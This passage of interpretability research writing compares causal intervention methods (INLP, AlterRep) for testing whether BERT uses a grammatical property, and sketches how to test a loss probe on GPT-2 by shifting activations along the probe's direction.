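INLP leaves most of the property in place, so a small effect on the model's behaviour would be weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property. AlterRep changes the property fully, and at most settings it eliminated nearly all of BERT's accuracy on the task, which had been 98.6%. But it also disturbs the number of a nearby noun, the other property that Canby and colleagues tracked, so that disturbance could account for some of the effect. No method was reliable in every layer. Nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12.

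For a probe of loss, the equivalent experiment would move the activation along the probe's direction and measure the next-token probabilities. Selectivity is harder to achieve here than with grammar, because the same direction partly reflects confidence. The researcher would need separate probes to check that the intervention does not change information about confidence. On GPT-2, activations normally vary little along the probe's direction, so a large push along it could disrupt the model simply by being unusual. Random directions are a useful comparison, but they should have similarly low variance.

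There is also some tension between saying that a signal is absent from the output and saying that the network uses it. If a signal affected the next-token probabilities, a good enough control based on the output would normally absorb it. A remainder that leaves no trace in those probabilities could still affect later tokens, whose computation can draw on the activations at earlier positions. An intervention to test this would have to change the activation at one token and measure the probabilities at the tokens that follow.
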